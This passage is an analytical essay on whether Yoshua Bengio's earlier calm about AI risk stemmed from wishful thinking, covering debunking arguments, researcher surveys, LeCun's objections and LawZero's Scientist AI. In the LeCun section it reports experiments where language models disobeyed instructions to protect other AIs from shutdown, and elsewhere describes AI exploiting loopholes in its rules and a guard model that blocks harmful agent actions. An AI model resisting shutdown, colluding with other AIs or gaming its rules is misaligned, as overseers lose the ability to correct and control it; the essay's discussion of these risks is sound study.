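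Nobody yet knows how advanced AI will turn out, but the outcome won't change how well Bengio reasoned in 2019. It will only change how his reasoning looks. His calm back then may seem sensible, and his later confession an overreaction, if people learn to control advanced AI without much trouble, but the same calm will seem unforgivable if there is a catastrophe.

### What would make a self-diagnosis credible

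Records from the time are the best protection against hindsight and selective memory, because the person who made them didn't know what he would later want to explain. Bengio's old interviews show what he was willing to say in public, but private records would show wishful thinking more clearly. If he wrote down his evaluation of Russell's book, it would show which arguments he thought were weak before he had any reason to regret that judgment. It would be even better to have a diary entry in which he wrote that the book had upset him and that he had decided to think about something else.

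Students and colleagues can help, but mostly by reporting what they saw. In the job-applicant study, outsiders explained the women's judgments much as the women did, because both groups drew on the same ideas about what influences people. A colleague who agrees that Bengio was protecting his self-image may likewise be repeating a common theory of human nature. If the colleague remembers Bengio changing the subject whenever catastrophic risk came up, that is evidence. A witness's opinion is also more useful if he formed it independently. Krueger's account of their email argument includes the kind of detail a witness can provide, but Bengio thanks Krueger at the end of his 2023 essay, so the two men's explanations may have influenced each other.

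The details of the confession should also fit bias better than honest error. Much of what Bengio describes fits both equally well. One exception is that, in the open letter of October 2026, he recalls telling himself that other people would find the fixes in time. Someone who was calm only because he thought the danger was a century away would have had little need for that reassurance. A person who gives himself more reassurances than he needs may be trying to suppress a worry. But Bengio first mentioned this memory long after he had settled on bias as the explanation, which weakens it as evidence.

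A self-diagnosis is more believable if it also counts against what the speaker thinks now. Imagine a doctor who says she used to overprescribe a drug because its maker flattered her. If she adds that shame may be the only reason she now distrusts everything the company sells, she gives her patients a reason to doubt her present advice too. She gains nothing by admitting this, and she could hardly have thought of it without examining herself carefully. Bengio partly does this when he includes himself among the people whose certainty may have emotional causes. He would be more convincing if he said which of his present beliefs about AI he would least like to give up, and whether he has looked for evidence against it.

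## What the confessions show about researchers who remain unworried

Bengio was probably calm about AI before 2023 partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. Many researchers who are still calm also have work to feel good about, so one might conclude that they are making the same mistake. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it, whatever reasons people offer for it.

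### The argument step by step

Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. A wish to feel good about his work helped keep Bengio from taking catastrophic risk seriously.
2. Researchers who are unworried today are in much the same situation as he was.
3. So a similar wish probably helps to keep them unworried.
4. An opinion that a wish has shaped is weaker evidence than an opinion formed without one.
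5. So the opinions of unworried researchers deserve less weight than their expertise alone would suggest.

One familiar objection to step 4 is that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A man may trust his business partner only because he couldn't bear to be wrong about him, and the partner may still be honest. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and held that someone who has good reasons for a belief can simply count himself lucky that his upbringing inclined him towards it. Vavova disagrees. A person who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, although hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. He now knows he would have held the belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that he holds it is no longer a reason to think it true, even though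 he hasn't learned that it is false.

The objection is right about arguments, though. If an unworried researcher publishes his case, readers can check it, whatever he was hoping for when he wrote it. His motives matter only to people who take his word, including most politicians and journalists, who can't judge the technical case themselves. Step 4 holds for them, because a researcher's calm gives them no information about the risk if he would have been calm whatever the evidence.

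Step 3 is much harder to establish. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how people try to show that an opponent is biased, and finds most of their methods inadequate. A worried person might reason that the danger is plain, that the unworried researcher is clever and has seen the same evidence, and that only bias can explain his mistake. Anyone could dismiss any opponent this way, because the reasoning assumes from the start that the opponent is wrong. It is fair only when the evidence compels a single answer, as photographs from space do about the shape of the Earth. Evidence about machines that nobody has built yet doesn't compel a single answer. The worried person might instead reason that one side must be biased and, having found no bias in himself, conclude that it is the other side. But most people who look for bias in themselves find none,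 whether or not it is there.

Bengio's confession supports a better method, which is to name something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to the opponent. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion without assuming that Kirsten was better. But Ballantyne adds that if the father judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, knowing that he is the father is no longer enough. Anyone who wants to debunk an opinion also has to look for anything that might have counteracted the bias, and Ballantyne doubts that people often do this for those who disagree with them.

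A career in AI gives a researcher a personal stake in whether AI is dangerous, and Bengio admits that his stake affected his judgment. But most AI researchers have less at stake than he had. Half of the researchers in a large 2023 survey had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, and someone five years into a subject can leave it without giving up a life's work. Other researchers have had some practice at setting such a stake aside, perhaps because they have worked on safety or have publicly abandoned a favourite theory before. The comparison with Bengio therefore fits some unworried researchers well and others poorly.

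Vavova argues that such a suspicion should lower people's confidence to the extent that it gives them good reason to think they are mistaken, and that this reason must not depend on the belief in dispute. In one example, you volunteer for a study, watch a short video and read data that convince you that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenter then tells you that half the volunteers saw hidden images in the video that made them read the data one way, but won't say which half you were in. You should now be much less sure about pets, even if you in fact saw no hidden images. The experimenter might also have been under some hidden influence, but she has no evidence that she was, so she can keep her beliefs. A bare possibility of error isn't enough, because people would then have to give up almost all their beliefs.

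An unworried researcher who reads Bengio's confession is somewhere between the volunteer and the experimenter. The researcher has more than a bare possibility of bias to consider, because a colleague with similar training has reported that a wish misled him about the same question. But nobody can give the researcher a figure for the odds, such as one in two. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations gray cases, in which learning of the influence is a reason for unease but not for giving up the belief.

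Unease can still be a reason to check. Ballantyne compares the problem to that of a pilot at high altitude who knows that thin air ruins people's judgment while leaving them feeling sharp. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't help, because she would be using the same brain, so she needs an oxygen meter. No such meter exists for wishful thinking, and Ballantyne reports that one standard remedy, arguing against one's own view, can leave people more convinced of it. The nearest substitute may be for a researcher to write down in advance which experimental results would worry him and give the list to a colleague who disagrees. Bengio's confession is a good reason for a researcher to do that, but a weaker reason for outsiders to assume he would fail the test.

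### Companies, students and everyone else

Bengio extends his diagnosis to other people. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that people at AI companies mostly don't choose their optimism consciously, but drift towards thoughts that let them feel good about themselves and their work. He thinks academics do the same. He also described competitive pressure, which has less to do with wishes. From talking to people inside the leading companies, he believes they are so intent on keeping up with competitors that they put all their attention into small changes to their current methods. The kind of shared denial described in Roland Bénabou's model of groupthink could make this worse.

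He said many of his students seem to understand his warnings and generally agree, but then they think about their careers, their families and the salaries they need. This puzzles him because graduates of his group earned far less ten or fifteen years ago and were less anxious about pay. He wonders whether today's enormous salaries have made pay a matter of status.

These students accept that the danger is real but don't act on it, so they can't be called unworried. Their failing differs from the one Bengio confesses. If anything, they are evidence against the debunking argument, because they have come to believe something that is bad for their careers. Perhaps they can live with the belief because they don't let it change what they do. Some people who keep jobs at AI companies also see danger.

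Rob Wiblin is most frustrated by people who seem to be fooling themselves because they own shares in an AI company. But many people with no such stake are also unworried, so he suspects that worried and unworried people reason differently about technologies that don't exist yet.

Bengio says that the vast majority of the public don't grasp the danger quickly either, nor do most people in the dozen or more governments he had talked to over the previous year. Few of them have work in AI to protect, and he mentions other causes in their case, such as a gut feeling that machines could never be like people, and the fact that they don't see robots killing anyone when they look out of the window. Those causes would affect AI researchers too, so a researcher who remains unworried may be calm for the same reasons as everyone else.

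### Who is unworried

In the largest survey of AI researchers, those in industry and those in academia gave the same median estimate of catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The median respondent in each group put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 5%. If money kept researchers calm, those in industry should have given a lower estimate. Bengio's explanation predicts similar estimates, because both groups have work to be proud of, but the medians would also match if no bias were operating at all.

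The same survey makes it harder to say which researchers are unworried. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Between 38% and 51% of all respondents put that chance at 10% or more, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. A researcher who sees one chance in twenty of extinction and goes on with his work as before still acknowledges the danger. He resembles Bengio in 2019, who had accepted much of the argument but didn't ask what he should do about it.

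Forecasts in the survey also varied with factors unrelated to wishful thinking. Respondents who named the year by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Others instead gave the probability that this would happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest, a gap almost as large as the 13 years by which the overall forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. These influences are large enough that any effect of wishful thinking would be hard to detect in the answers.

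Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at what unworried researchers believe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and about a tenth replied. In all, 111 people took part. They rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
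|---|---|---|---|
| AI as capable as the best scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated. But the averages are consistent with an industry group of only 14 people, and a gap of 0.3 between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also slightly less likely than academics to think that people can always turn AI off, which is not what one would expect if money were making them complacent.

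The safety researchers differ greatly from both groups, although there seem to have been only seven of them. Most came from a fellowship for people who already wanted to work on AI safety, so their worry probably led them to the job. This makes the gap less disturbing than one Vavova discusses. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that people who had studied there tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He had picked Oxford more or less on a whim, so he had reason to suspect that studying there had given him his opinion.

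Researchers who knew the safety literature better tended to be more worried. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term covers the argument about off switches that David Krueger sent to Bengio. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well, 15% thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that the median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among researchers who had thought more about the question and 5% among those who had thought less.

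Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. That would be inattention, not motivated reasoning, unless people avoided the literature because of what they might find there. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether his respondents thought the risks overstated. It is also unclear whether familiarity or worry comes first, since worried people have more reason to read, as Bengio did after ChatGPT. Field also gave each respondent a short text, such as a passage by Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed with any of the texts, but only about 20 people finished each version, so he could have detected only a large effect.

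Newer figures look much more alarming, but they don't show how many researchers are unworried now, or why. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts questioned in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. However, a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is far less than a pandemic or a nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median member of an audience at Harvard, asked before the event began, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI catastrophe are not typical of AI researchers.

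### Answering the arguments

Wiblin also objected that explaining people's views by their biases is unlikely to persuade them. He admitted that he is tempted to explain other people's calm by their wish to feel good about their work. But when people tell him that he worries only because he has read too much science fiction, he finds it neither credible nor persuasive. He thought it necessary to engage with people's stated reasons, even if he suspects that something else moves them. Bengio's own remark about science fiction, years earlier, did not stop Krueger from worrying.

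Bengio agreed with Wiblin. He said that people who want more caution have to answer the arguments against it one by one, which is a lot of work and not very effective, but is part of being honest. He had already tried this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), which answers thirteen kinds of objection. One is the belief that had reassured him in 2019, that human-level AI is possible but decades away. He replies that nobody can be sure of the date, and that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so waiting until the machines are close would mean starting too late. This is a good answer to the view he used to hold, and it makes no claims about anyone's psychology.

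He answers people who expect companies to build only well-behaved AI by pointing out that an AI could exploit loopholes in its rules. Suppose engineers give a system a goal and written rules about what it must not do. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the system will search for a way to reach the goal while obeying only the letter of the rules, as a team of clever lawyers would. People amend laws when companies find loopholes, but they may not get many chances to fix the rules for a machine that is smarter than the lawyers.

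Some critics compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward or punishment makes even a tiny probability of God's existence decisive. Bengio answers that the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% is not tiny, and that the losses needn't be infinite to justify precautions.

Much of Bengio's post depends on his view that, with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the objections fall well short of that. An unworried researcher could concede nearly every reply and still think the chance of catastrophe too small to justify slowing down. They would then disagree with Bengio about how much precaution a small risk deserves, and knowing anyone's motives wouldn't settle that either. Bengio also brings up motives himself, remarking that the case for speeding AI up often comes from very rich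 people and company lobbyists with money at stake. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the claim that slowing down would delay medicines that could save lives. He gives a better answer when he says that we should accept finding a cure for cancer a little later if hurrying means risking everyone's life.

### Other confessions

Step 3 would be stronger if many researchers had come forward with stories like Bengio's. Hinton is the obvious candidate, but his regrets describe ordinary inattention. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story is closer to Bengio's. In 2000 he helped found an institute to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and later became one of the best-known people warning against it. He described in a series of essays in 2008 how his enthusiasm for intelligence and technology had led him to assume that a clever enough machine would also be good, and how slowly he gave up that assumption.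 His case suggests that the bias is real, but also that people can have it without being in Bengio's situation, since Yudkowsky was about twenty and had no career to protect.

It would be hard to draw conclusions even from a long list of confessions. Ballantyne mentions a philosophical thesis, going back to Kant, that people can't regard a belief as biased while they still hold it. If that is right, researchers can make a confession like Bengio's only after they have changed their minds, so everyone who confesses to having been too calm is now worried. Researchers who examined their calm, found good reasons for it and stayed calm have nothing to confess, and journalists don't ask them for the story. A shortage of confessions wouldn't show that the bias is rare either, because very few people publish an essay about their own psychology when they revise an estimate.

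### LeCun

Ignorance of the arguments can't easily explain why Yann LeCun remains unworried. He debated them with Stuart Russell in 2019, and Bengio says he has had many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun." Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%.

Yann LeCun, who still rejects warnings of catastrophic risk, has given several reasons. In his 2019 article with Tony Zador, he argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution made them so, and that machines, which didn't evolve, will have no such drives unless someone builds them in. He told Stuart Russell that designers could correct a machine's objectives as problems appeared, much as societies use laws to correct people's behaviour. He also holds that language models such as the one behind ChatGPT will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack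 a working understanding of the physical world. He thinks machines that have this understanding will need a different design, and that their designers can give them goals and safeguards they cannot override. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company that works on such designs.

LeCun's argument from evolution now looks weak. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that language models learn by imitating people and so pick up people's drive to preserve themselves, and that in experiments some have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, though nobody deliberately built that in. Bengio's point about loopholes also weakens LeCun's comparison with laws. LeCun can reply that these are faults of language models, which he expects engineers to abandon. Bengio partly agrees, since he thinks current training methods are dangerous and is working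 on an alternative, a system that learns to judge what is true without having goals. Both men believe that people could build advanced AI safely. They disagree about whether present methods will become dangerous before anyone replaces them, which is a technical question that LeCun's motives don't help answer.

LeCun has at least as much reason for wishful thinking as Bengio had. He has spent his career on neural networks, worked for a large technology company for twelve years, and now has his own company. He has also said many times in public that the fears are unfounded. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people who have committed to the view that all will be well find it very hard to back down, because they want to feel good about what they said in the past.

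Other facts count against bias as the explanation for LeCun's lack of worry. He tells the AI industry that its main product is a dead end, which someone who only wanted to be comfortable would be unlikely to say, although the claim also favors his own line of research. He was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, so his refusal to join a new majority may be a habit that has served him well. His two fellow laureates, Hinton and Bengio, had much the same careers and changed their minds, which suggests that a life spent on deep learning isn't enough to blind a person to the danger.

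LeCun's interest in AI turning out well was obvious before Bengio said anything about himself. Bengio's confession adds testimony that such an interest can sway a founder of the field for years without his noticing. People who trust LeCun because of his standing should trust him a little less, but those who had already allowed for his career need to adjust very little. His claims about language models deserve the same scrutiny as before. If he does resemble Bengio, his wish for AI to turn out well has probably had less effect on his forecast than on his confidence that no precautions are needed in case the forecast is wrong. Even a probability of catastrophe just under 1% would be far higher than most people accept from a power station or an airliner, so he owes the public a defense of that confidence more than of the number itself.

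## What the same reasoning shows about researchers who warn

Anyone who discounts LeCun's calm because he has a stake in it should also ask what stake people who warn of catastrophe have in their alarm. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told Bengio that there is "a mirror discourse on the other side", in which critics say that people like Wiblin and Bengio want to believe their safety work is important. Wiblin doesn't believe this about himself, but few people believe such things about themselves. The engineers whose optimism Bengio attributes to a wish to feel good about their work presumably don't either.

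### What the critics say

Critics often say that people worried about AI have read too much science fiction, and Bengio said so himself in 2014. LeCun offers a psychological explanation. According to Digital Trends, he told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines". TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he has likened such fears to an "apocalyptic cult". Hinton and Bengio share those fears, so LeCun's explanation has to account for theirs too.

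This explanation doesn't fit Bengio well, because in 2019 he gave the New York Times much the same account of why people fear rebellious machines. People do make errors they have warned others about, but Bengio would have had to forget a point he had made in public only four years before. More probably he remembered it and decided that it no longer applied, because he now thinks machines trained to imitate people acquire some human drives.

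LeCun also has an explanation for the warnings that needs no hidden motive. In May 2026 he was still arguing that language models are a dead end, in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning subtitled "Why Hinton is Wrong". If he is right, Hinton and Bengio may have made an honest error by mistaking fluent language for general intelligence, and anyone could check this by watching what the models go on to do. When he discussed the 2023 pause letter with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said he thought few people really believed AI would suddenly eliminate humanity, and he agreed with the signatories who wanted AI systems to be controllable and factual.

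Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University who once worked under Bengio, put more weight on motives in a 2023 interview with VentureBeat. He said too many people in Silicon Valley have a "savior complex" and want to rescue everyone from a doom that only they can see and prevent. He thought extinction got so much attention partly because it is "a great story". He also blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, for driving the whole discussion. His interviewer brought up funding. The Center for AI Safety, which published a statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio signed, said it got over 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are prominent in that movement.

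Cho was more careful about Hinton and Bengio themselves, saying that he had immense respect for both and that scientists are entitled to different views of the future. He objected to what he called the "hero scientist" story. Thousands of people built machine learning over decades, yet the organisers of open letters always put the same two names at the top. This is a fair complaint whether or not AI is dangerous. Bengio's prizes show that he understands neural networks, but not that he can predict what companies and governments will do with them.

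Cho said he seldom tells people his own view of the risk because "my authority is not well-calibrated". A critic could find a motive for him as well. He was spending half his time designing drugs with AI at the biotechnology company Genentech, and he wanted the public to hear more about AI's small successes. Nearly everyone who knows enough about AI to have a useful opinion has some stake in it, so motives are easy to find, but it is harder to show that a motive affected what a particular person believes.

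### How well these motives fit Bengio

An attraction to science fiction is a poor explanation for Bengio's warnings. For years he accused other people of being swayed by it, and he still said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that many of the risks feel like science fiction to him. If he had found the stories attractive, he would probably have become interested in the subject sooner, especially with a student as persistent as David Krueger.

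Money from safety donors doesn't explain his alarm either. A year after he accepted Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for safety research, he was still saying that loss of control didn't concern him. His current nonprofit, LawZero, does depend on such donors, but it began in June 2025, two years after he raised the alarm. Goldman lists Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and the Gates Foundation among LawZero's backers.

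A wish to matter is more plausible, though he had already won his field's highest prize and had little need of more recognition. Garrison Lovely's publication Obsolete also describes him as a counterexample to the idea that people who fear extinction ignore AI's present harms, since he had spent years working on those harms. He could therefore feel useful to society without believing that AI threatened humanity.

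After 2023 he could no longer take the same pride in his old research, and warning people about AI gave him something else to be proud of. He told 80,000 Hours that people should "go back to feeling good about our actions" by choosing actions that might help. He blames much the same wish to feel good about his work for his earlier mistake, though he now has better work to feel good about. That wish can't easily explain why he became alarmed, because he could have kept his old pride by staying calm. But it could help keep him alarmed now, when so much of what he does assumes that the danger is real.

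### Companies that call their own product dangerous

The leaders of AI companies have a commercial interest in how people respond to the danger, and in September 2026 that interest became the subject of a lawsuit. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that four chatbot subscribers were suing the four companies. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement between rivals and say it will give subscribers less for their money. They trace it to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,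 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who all slow down together can spend less and still keep their market positions. But a company that sincerely thinks its product is dangerous, and expects to lose its customers if it slows down alone, will also ask its rivals to slow down with it. Amodei at least asked in public and wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks, which people planning a secret cartel don't usually do. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without an exemption.

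The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety. He argues that the companies' interests make them the wrong people to write the rules, which could be true even if everything the companies say about the risk is correct.

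Reasons to suspect the companies don't apply to everyone who agrees with them. Hinton left Google before he began his warnings, and Bengio runs a nonprofit and has urged researchers to leave the leading companies. People who have worked in the industry evidently hold different opinions about the risk. Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and has worked for large technology companies, thinks talk of extinction is vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

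### Whether love distorted his judgment

Bengio says that love for his children moved him where argument had not, so emotion helped cause his present view as well as his old one. Cho told VentureBeat that people make subjective choices about both how likely each future is and how much it would matter, a distinction that helps show when emotion is a problem. Love can properly affect how much a future matters. A father has good reason to care more than a stranger does about a weak roof at his daughter's school, and to inspect it himself, but his love shouldn't affect how likely he thinks it is to collapse.

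Bengio mostly describes his love as a reason to look at the risk and to act. Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, call his change of mind more emotional than intellectual, and quote him wondering whether his grandchild would "have a life" at 21. But he had just given them an intellectual reason, which was that it is hard to be sure a neural network will behave well. He gave another in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), saying that machines had begun to handle language as well as people do. He says Alan Turing regarded this in 1950 as the threshold for building machines that could overtake us.

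Love is a poor explanation for his shorter forecast of human-level AI, because other AI researchers also shortened theirs between 2022 and 2023, and most of them had presumably not been through a crisis about their grandchildren.

But love could have raised Bengio's estimate of the danger. Wiblin recalled that in 2023 Bengio had put the chance of doom at 20%. That was more than twice the median in that year's large survey of AI researchers, even among those who had thought more about the question. Bengio may have given a higher figure because he knew more, was more frightened, or had a broader idea of doom.

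He no longer gives a figure, and he told Wiblin that there are no scientific data to calculate one from. But he said that unless the chance is as low as 10<sup>-20</sup>, or one in a hundred billion billion, he isn't happy and will do something about it. No evidence about AI could meet that standard. He can't mean it literally, because in the same interview he suggested aiming for about 99.999% assurance against deceptive AI, which leaves one chance in 100,000. Still, the 10<sup>-20</sup> remark shows how love could distort his judgment without changing any estimate, by making the size of the risk seem not to matter.

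Bengio avoided numbers in 2017, as he does now, so he didn't have to defend one either time. In 2017 he treated the uncertainty as a reason to carry on, but he now treats it as a reason for precaution.

Because Bengio loves his children, he also strongly wished the danger weren't real, and he looked for people who could tell him it wasn't. This makes it less likely that he talked himself into his fear, but the fear could still mislead him, just as nervous flyers can be too afraid even though they want to believe the plane is safe. Flyers can look up how often planes crash, but nobody has a record of how often superhuman machines escape control, so the best available check is for people who don't share Bengio's fear to examine his arguments. Judging by the record so far, love seems mainly to have changed what he was willing to look at, and perhaps also made him less interested in how large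 the risk is.

### LawZero and Bengio's growing optimism

Bengio has become more hopeful since founding LawZero, and this change tests his honesty with himself better than his fear does. He told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Over the past year, he said, his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, using a design he calls the Scientist AI.

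Today's chatbots learn to imitate what people write, and then to give answers that people like. Bengio thinks both kinds of training give them goals nobody chose. He would train a system on much the same text but label it differently. Most sentences would be labeled only as something somebody said. A much smaller number, such as proven theorems and the recorded outputs of computer programs, would be labeled as true. The system would then have to explain why people say what they say by assigning probabilities to possible facts about the world. If it read many claims that the Earth is flat, it might infer that the people making them belong to a group with a false belief. Users could put questions in the form used for true statements and get the system's estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what a person would say.

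Such a system could first serve as a guard on ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do harm, and block it if the chance is above a limit society has chosen. Bengio wants to later build agents from the same system by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal safely.

In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that his new optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. He said he could show that, under certain conditions, such a system has only a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The guarantee wouldn't stop people from misusing the system or removing its guard, and it would be lost if engineers adapted an existing model instead of training a new one. He had not yet published the mathematics, and LawZero still had to show that the method worked in practice.

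Bengio's own theory implies that the head of such a project will tend to overrate its chances, and he accepts that this applies to him. He told Wiblin that groupthink develops in any organisation and that "we all want to feel good about our work, including me", which leads to bias. But he described the effect of this bias only at AI companies, where he said it makes people a bit too optimistic that their safety methods will work. At LawZero, the same bias would make people too optimistic about the Scientist AI.

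The order of events also gives some reason for suspicion. In the interview with The Singju Post, he said he first felt better when he turned from what might happen to his family to what he could do about it. He came to think there might be a technical solution only after that. A person who has escaped anxiety by taking up a project has a strong motive to believe it will succeed.

Bengio also has to persuade other people of it. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more, and he expected a full-scale system to cost billions. According to Goldman, he admits that his optimism isn't common among people who focus on catastrophic risk. They know the problem well and would welcome a solution, so their doubts are some evidence against his optimism.

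Wiblin raised his own doubt by asking why companies weren't putting more money into the Scientist AI if, as Bengio believes, it might be more capable than present systems as well as safer. Bengio answered that he didn't think they really understood what he was doing, though he granted that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also blamed competitive pressure. He may well be right, but any inventor who can't get funding could give the same explanation.

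Wishful thinking does not seem to have taken over. He says that nobody, himself included, can be sure the companies' present methods will fail, and he wants people to try several approaches at once. He also remains worried about AI in general, and now thinks that a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Although a cynic would reply that this lets him stay alarmed while believing in his own invention, someone who only wanted comfort would be unlikely to choose a solution that does nothing about the catastrophe he considers more likely.

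Bengio also knows that he likes hearing his ideas praised. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, so when he wants one to criticize an idea of his, he tells it that the idea is somebody else's. LawZero could use the same kind of criticism from people, because it particularly wants to hire researchers who care about its mission, and they are probably the least willing to conclude that its method doesn't work.

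His planned experiments offer a better safeguard, if he runs them strictly. In one, LawZero will train an existing model further with the new method and measure whether it deceives less without becoming less able. He has already found that most freely available models do worse on standard tests after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. So if the new method lowers a model's scores, he will have a ready explanation that doesn't count against the method. LawZero could test that explanation by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training. If the new method lowered scores more than ordinary training did, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything but the method.

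### Who joins each side and what it costs to leave

Financial incentives mostly favour building AI. Wiblin says the leading companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He and Bengio agree that safety work pays less than making AI more powerful, though Wiblin says safety work still pays well by any normal standard. A student who mainly wants to be rich has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

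But these totals are a poor guide to the pressure on any one person. A village priest earns much less than a banker, yet he could lose his home, his living and most of his friends if he stopped believing in God. A safety researcher whose employer depends on a donor worried about AI risk is in a similar position. If she decides the danger is small, she may have to give up as much of her life as Bengio would have in 2019 if he had decided it was large. The wish to feel good about one's work is therefore about as strong on both sides, but it pushes them toward opposite conclusions.

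Safety researchers and people who build AI would disagree even if nobody were biased, because people choose their work partly according to what they already believe. Suppose 100 students read the same evidence and reach different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Fifty say 2%, thirty say 10% and twenty say 40%, for an average of 12%. The twenty most worried go into safety, along with ten of those who said 10%, and the other seventy build AI. The average estimate is now 30% among the safety researchers and about 4% among the builders, though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

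LeCun has said that people who are terrified of human-level AI are rarely the people who build AI models. Self-selection would produce that pattern whether or not the danger is real, because people who think a technology may kill everyone tend not to make a career of building it. It also makes worry among safety researchers weaker evidence than it seems, and the same is true of calm among engineers. Selection is probably stronger in safety research, since people join it because of the danger, while most people go into AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. But selection can't explain why Bengio is worried, because he entered the field to build intelligent machines, decades before he raised the alarm.

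Bengio would now find it harder to change his mind again. He says that committing to optimism in public makes it hard to back down, and committing to a warning must make it just as hard. If he decided that the danger was small, he would have to explain himself to LawZero's donors and staff, to the governments he has lobbied, and to any former students who had left their jobs because he asked them to.

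He says he is "totally at ease" with the possibility that he is wrong, and hopes that he is. That is easy to believe, since being wrong would mean that his family was safe. An unworried researcher who discovers his mistake learns both that he misjudged his work and that it is dangerous. So a worried researcher would find it much more welcome to learn he was wrong, even if admitting it publicly would be just as embarrassing.

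But a worried researcher is also less likely to get clear evidence that he was wrong. Someone who says human-level AI is decades away may have to reconsider when the next model comes out, as Bengio did after ChatGPT, but a researcher who warns of a catastrophe without giving a date can always say it hasn't happened yet. Events could at least have proved Bengio's 2023 forecast of 5 to 20 years wrong, but in early 2026 he said in the Singju Post interview that he was "fairly agnostic about timelines". That may be the more honest answer, but it sets no date by which events could show he was too worried.

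## How much weight to give a confession and a change of mind

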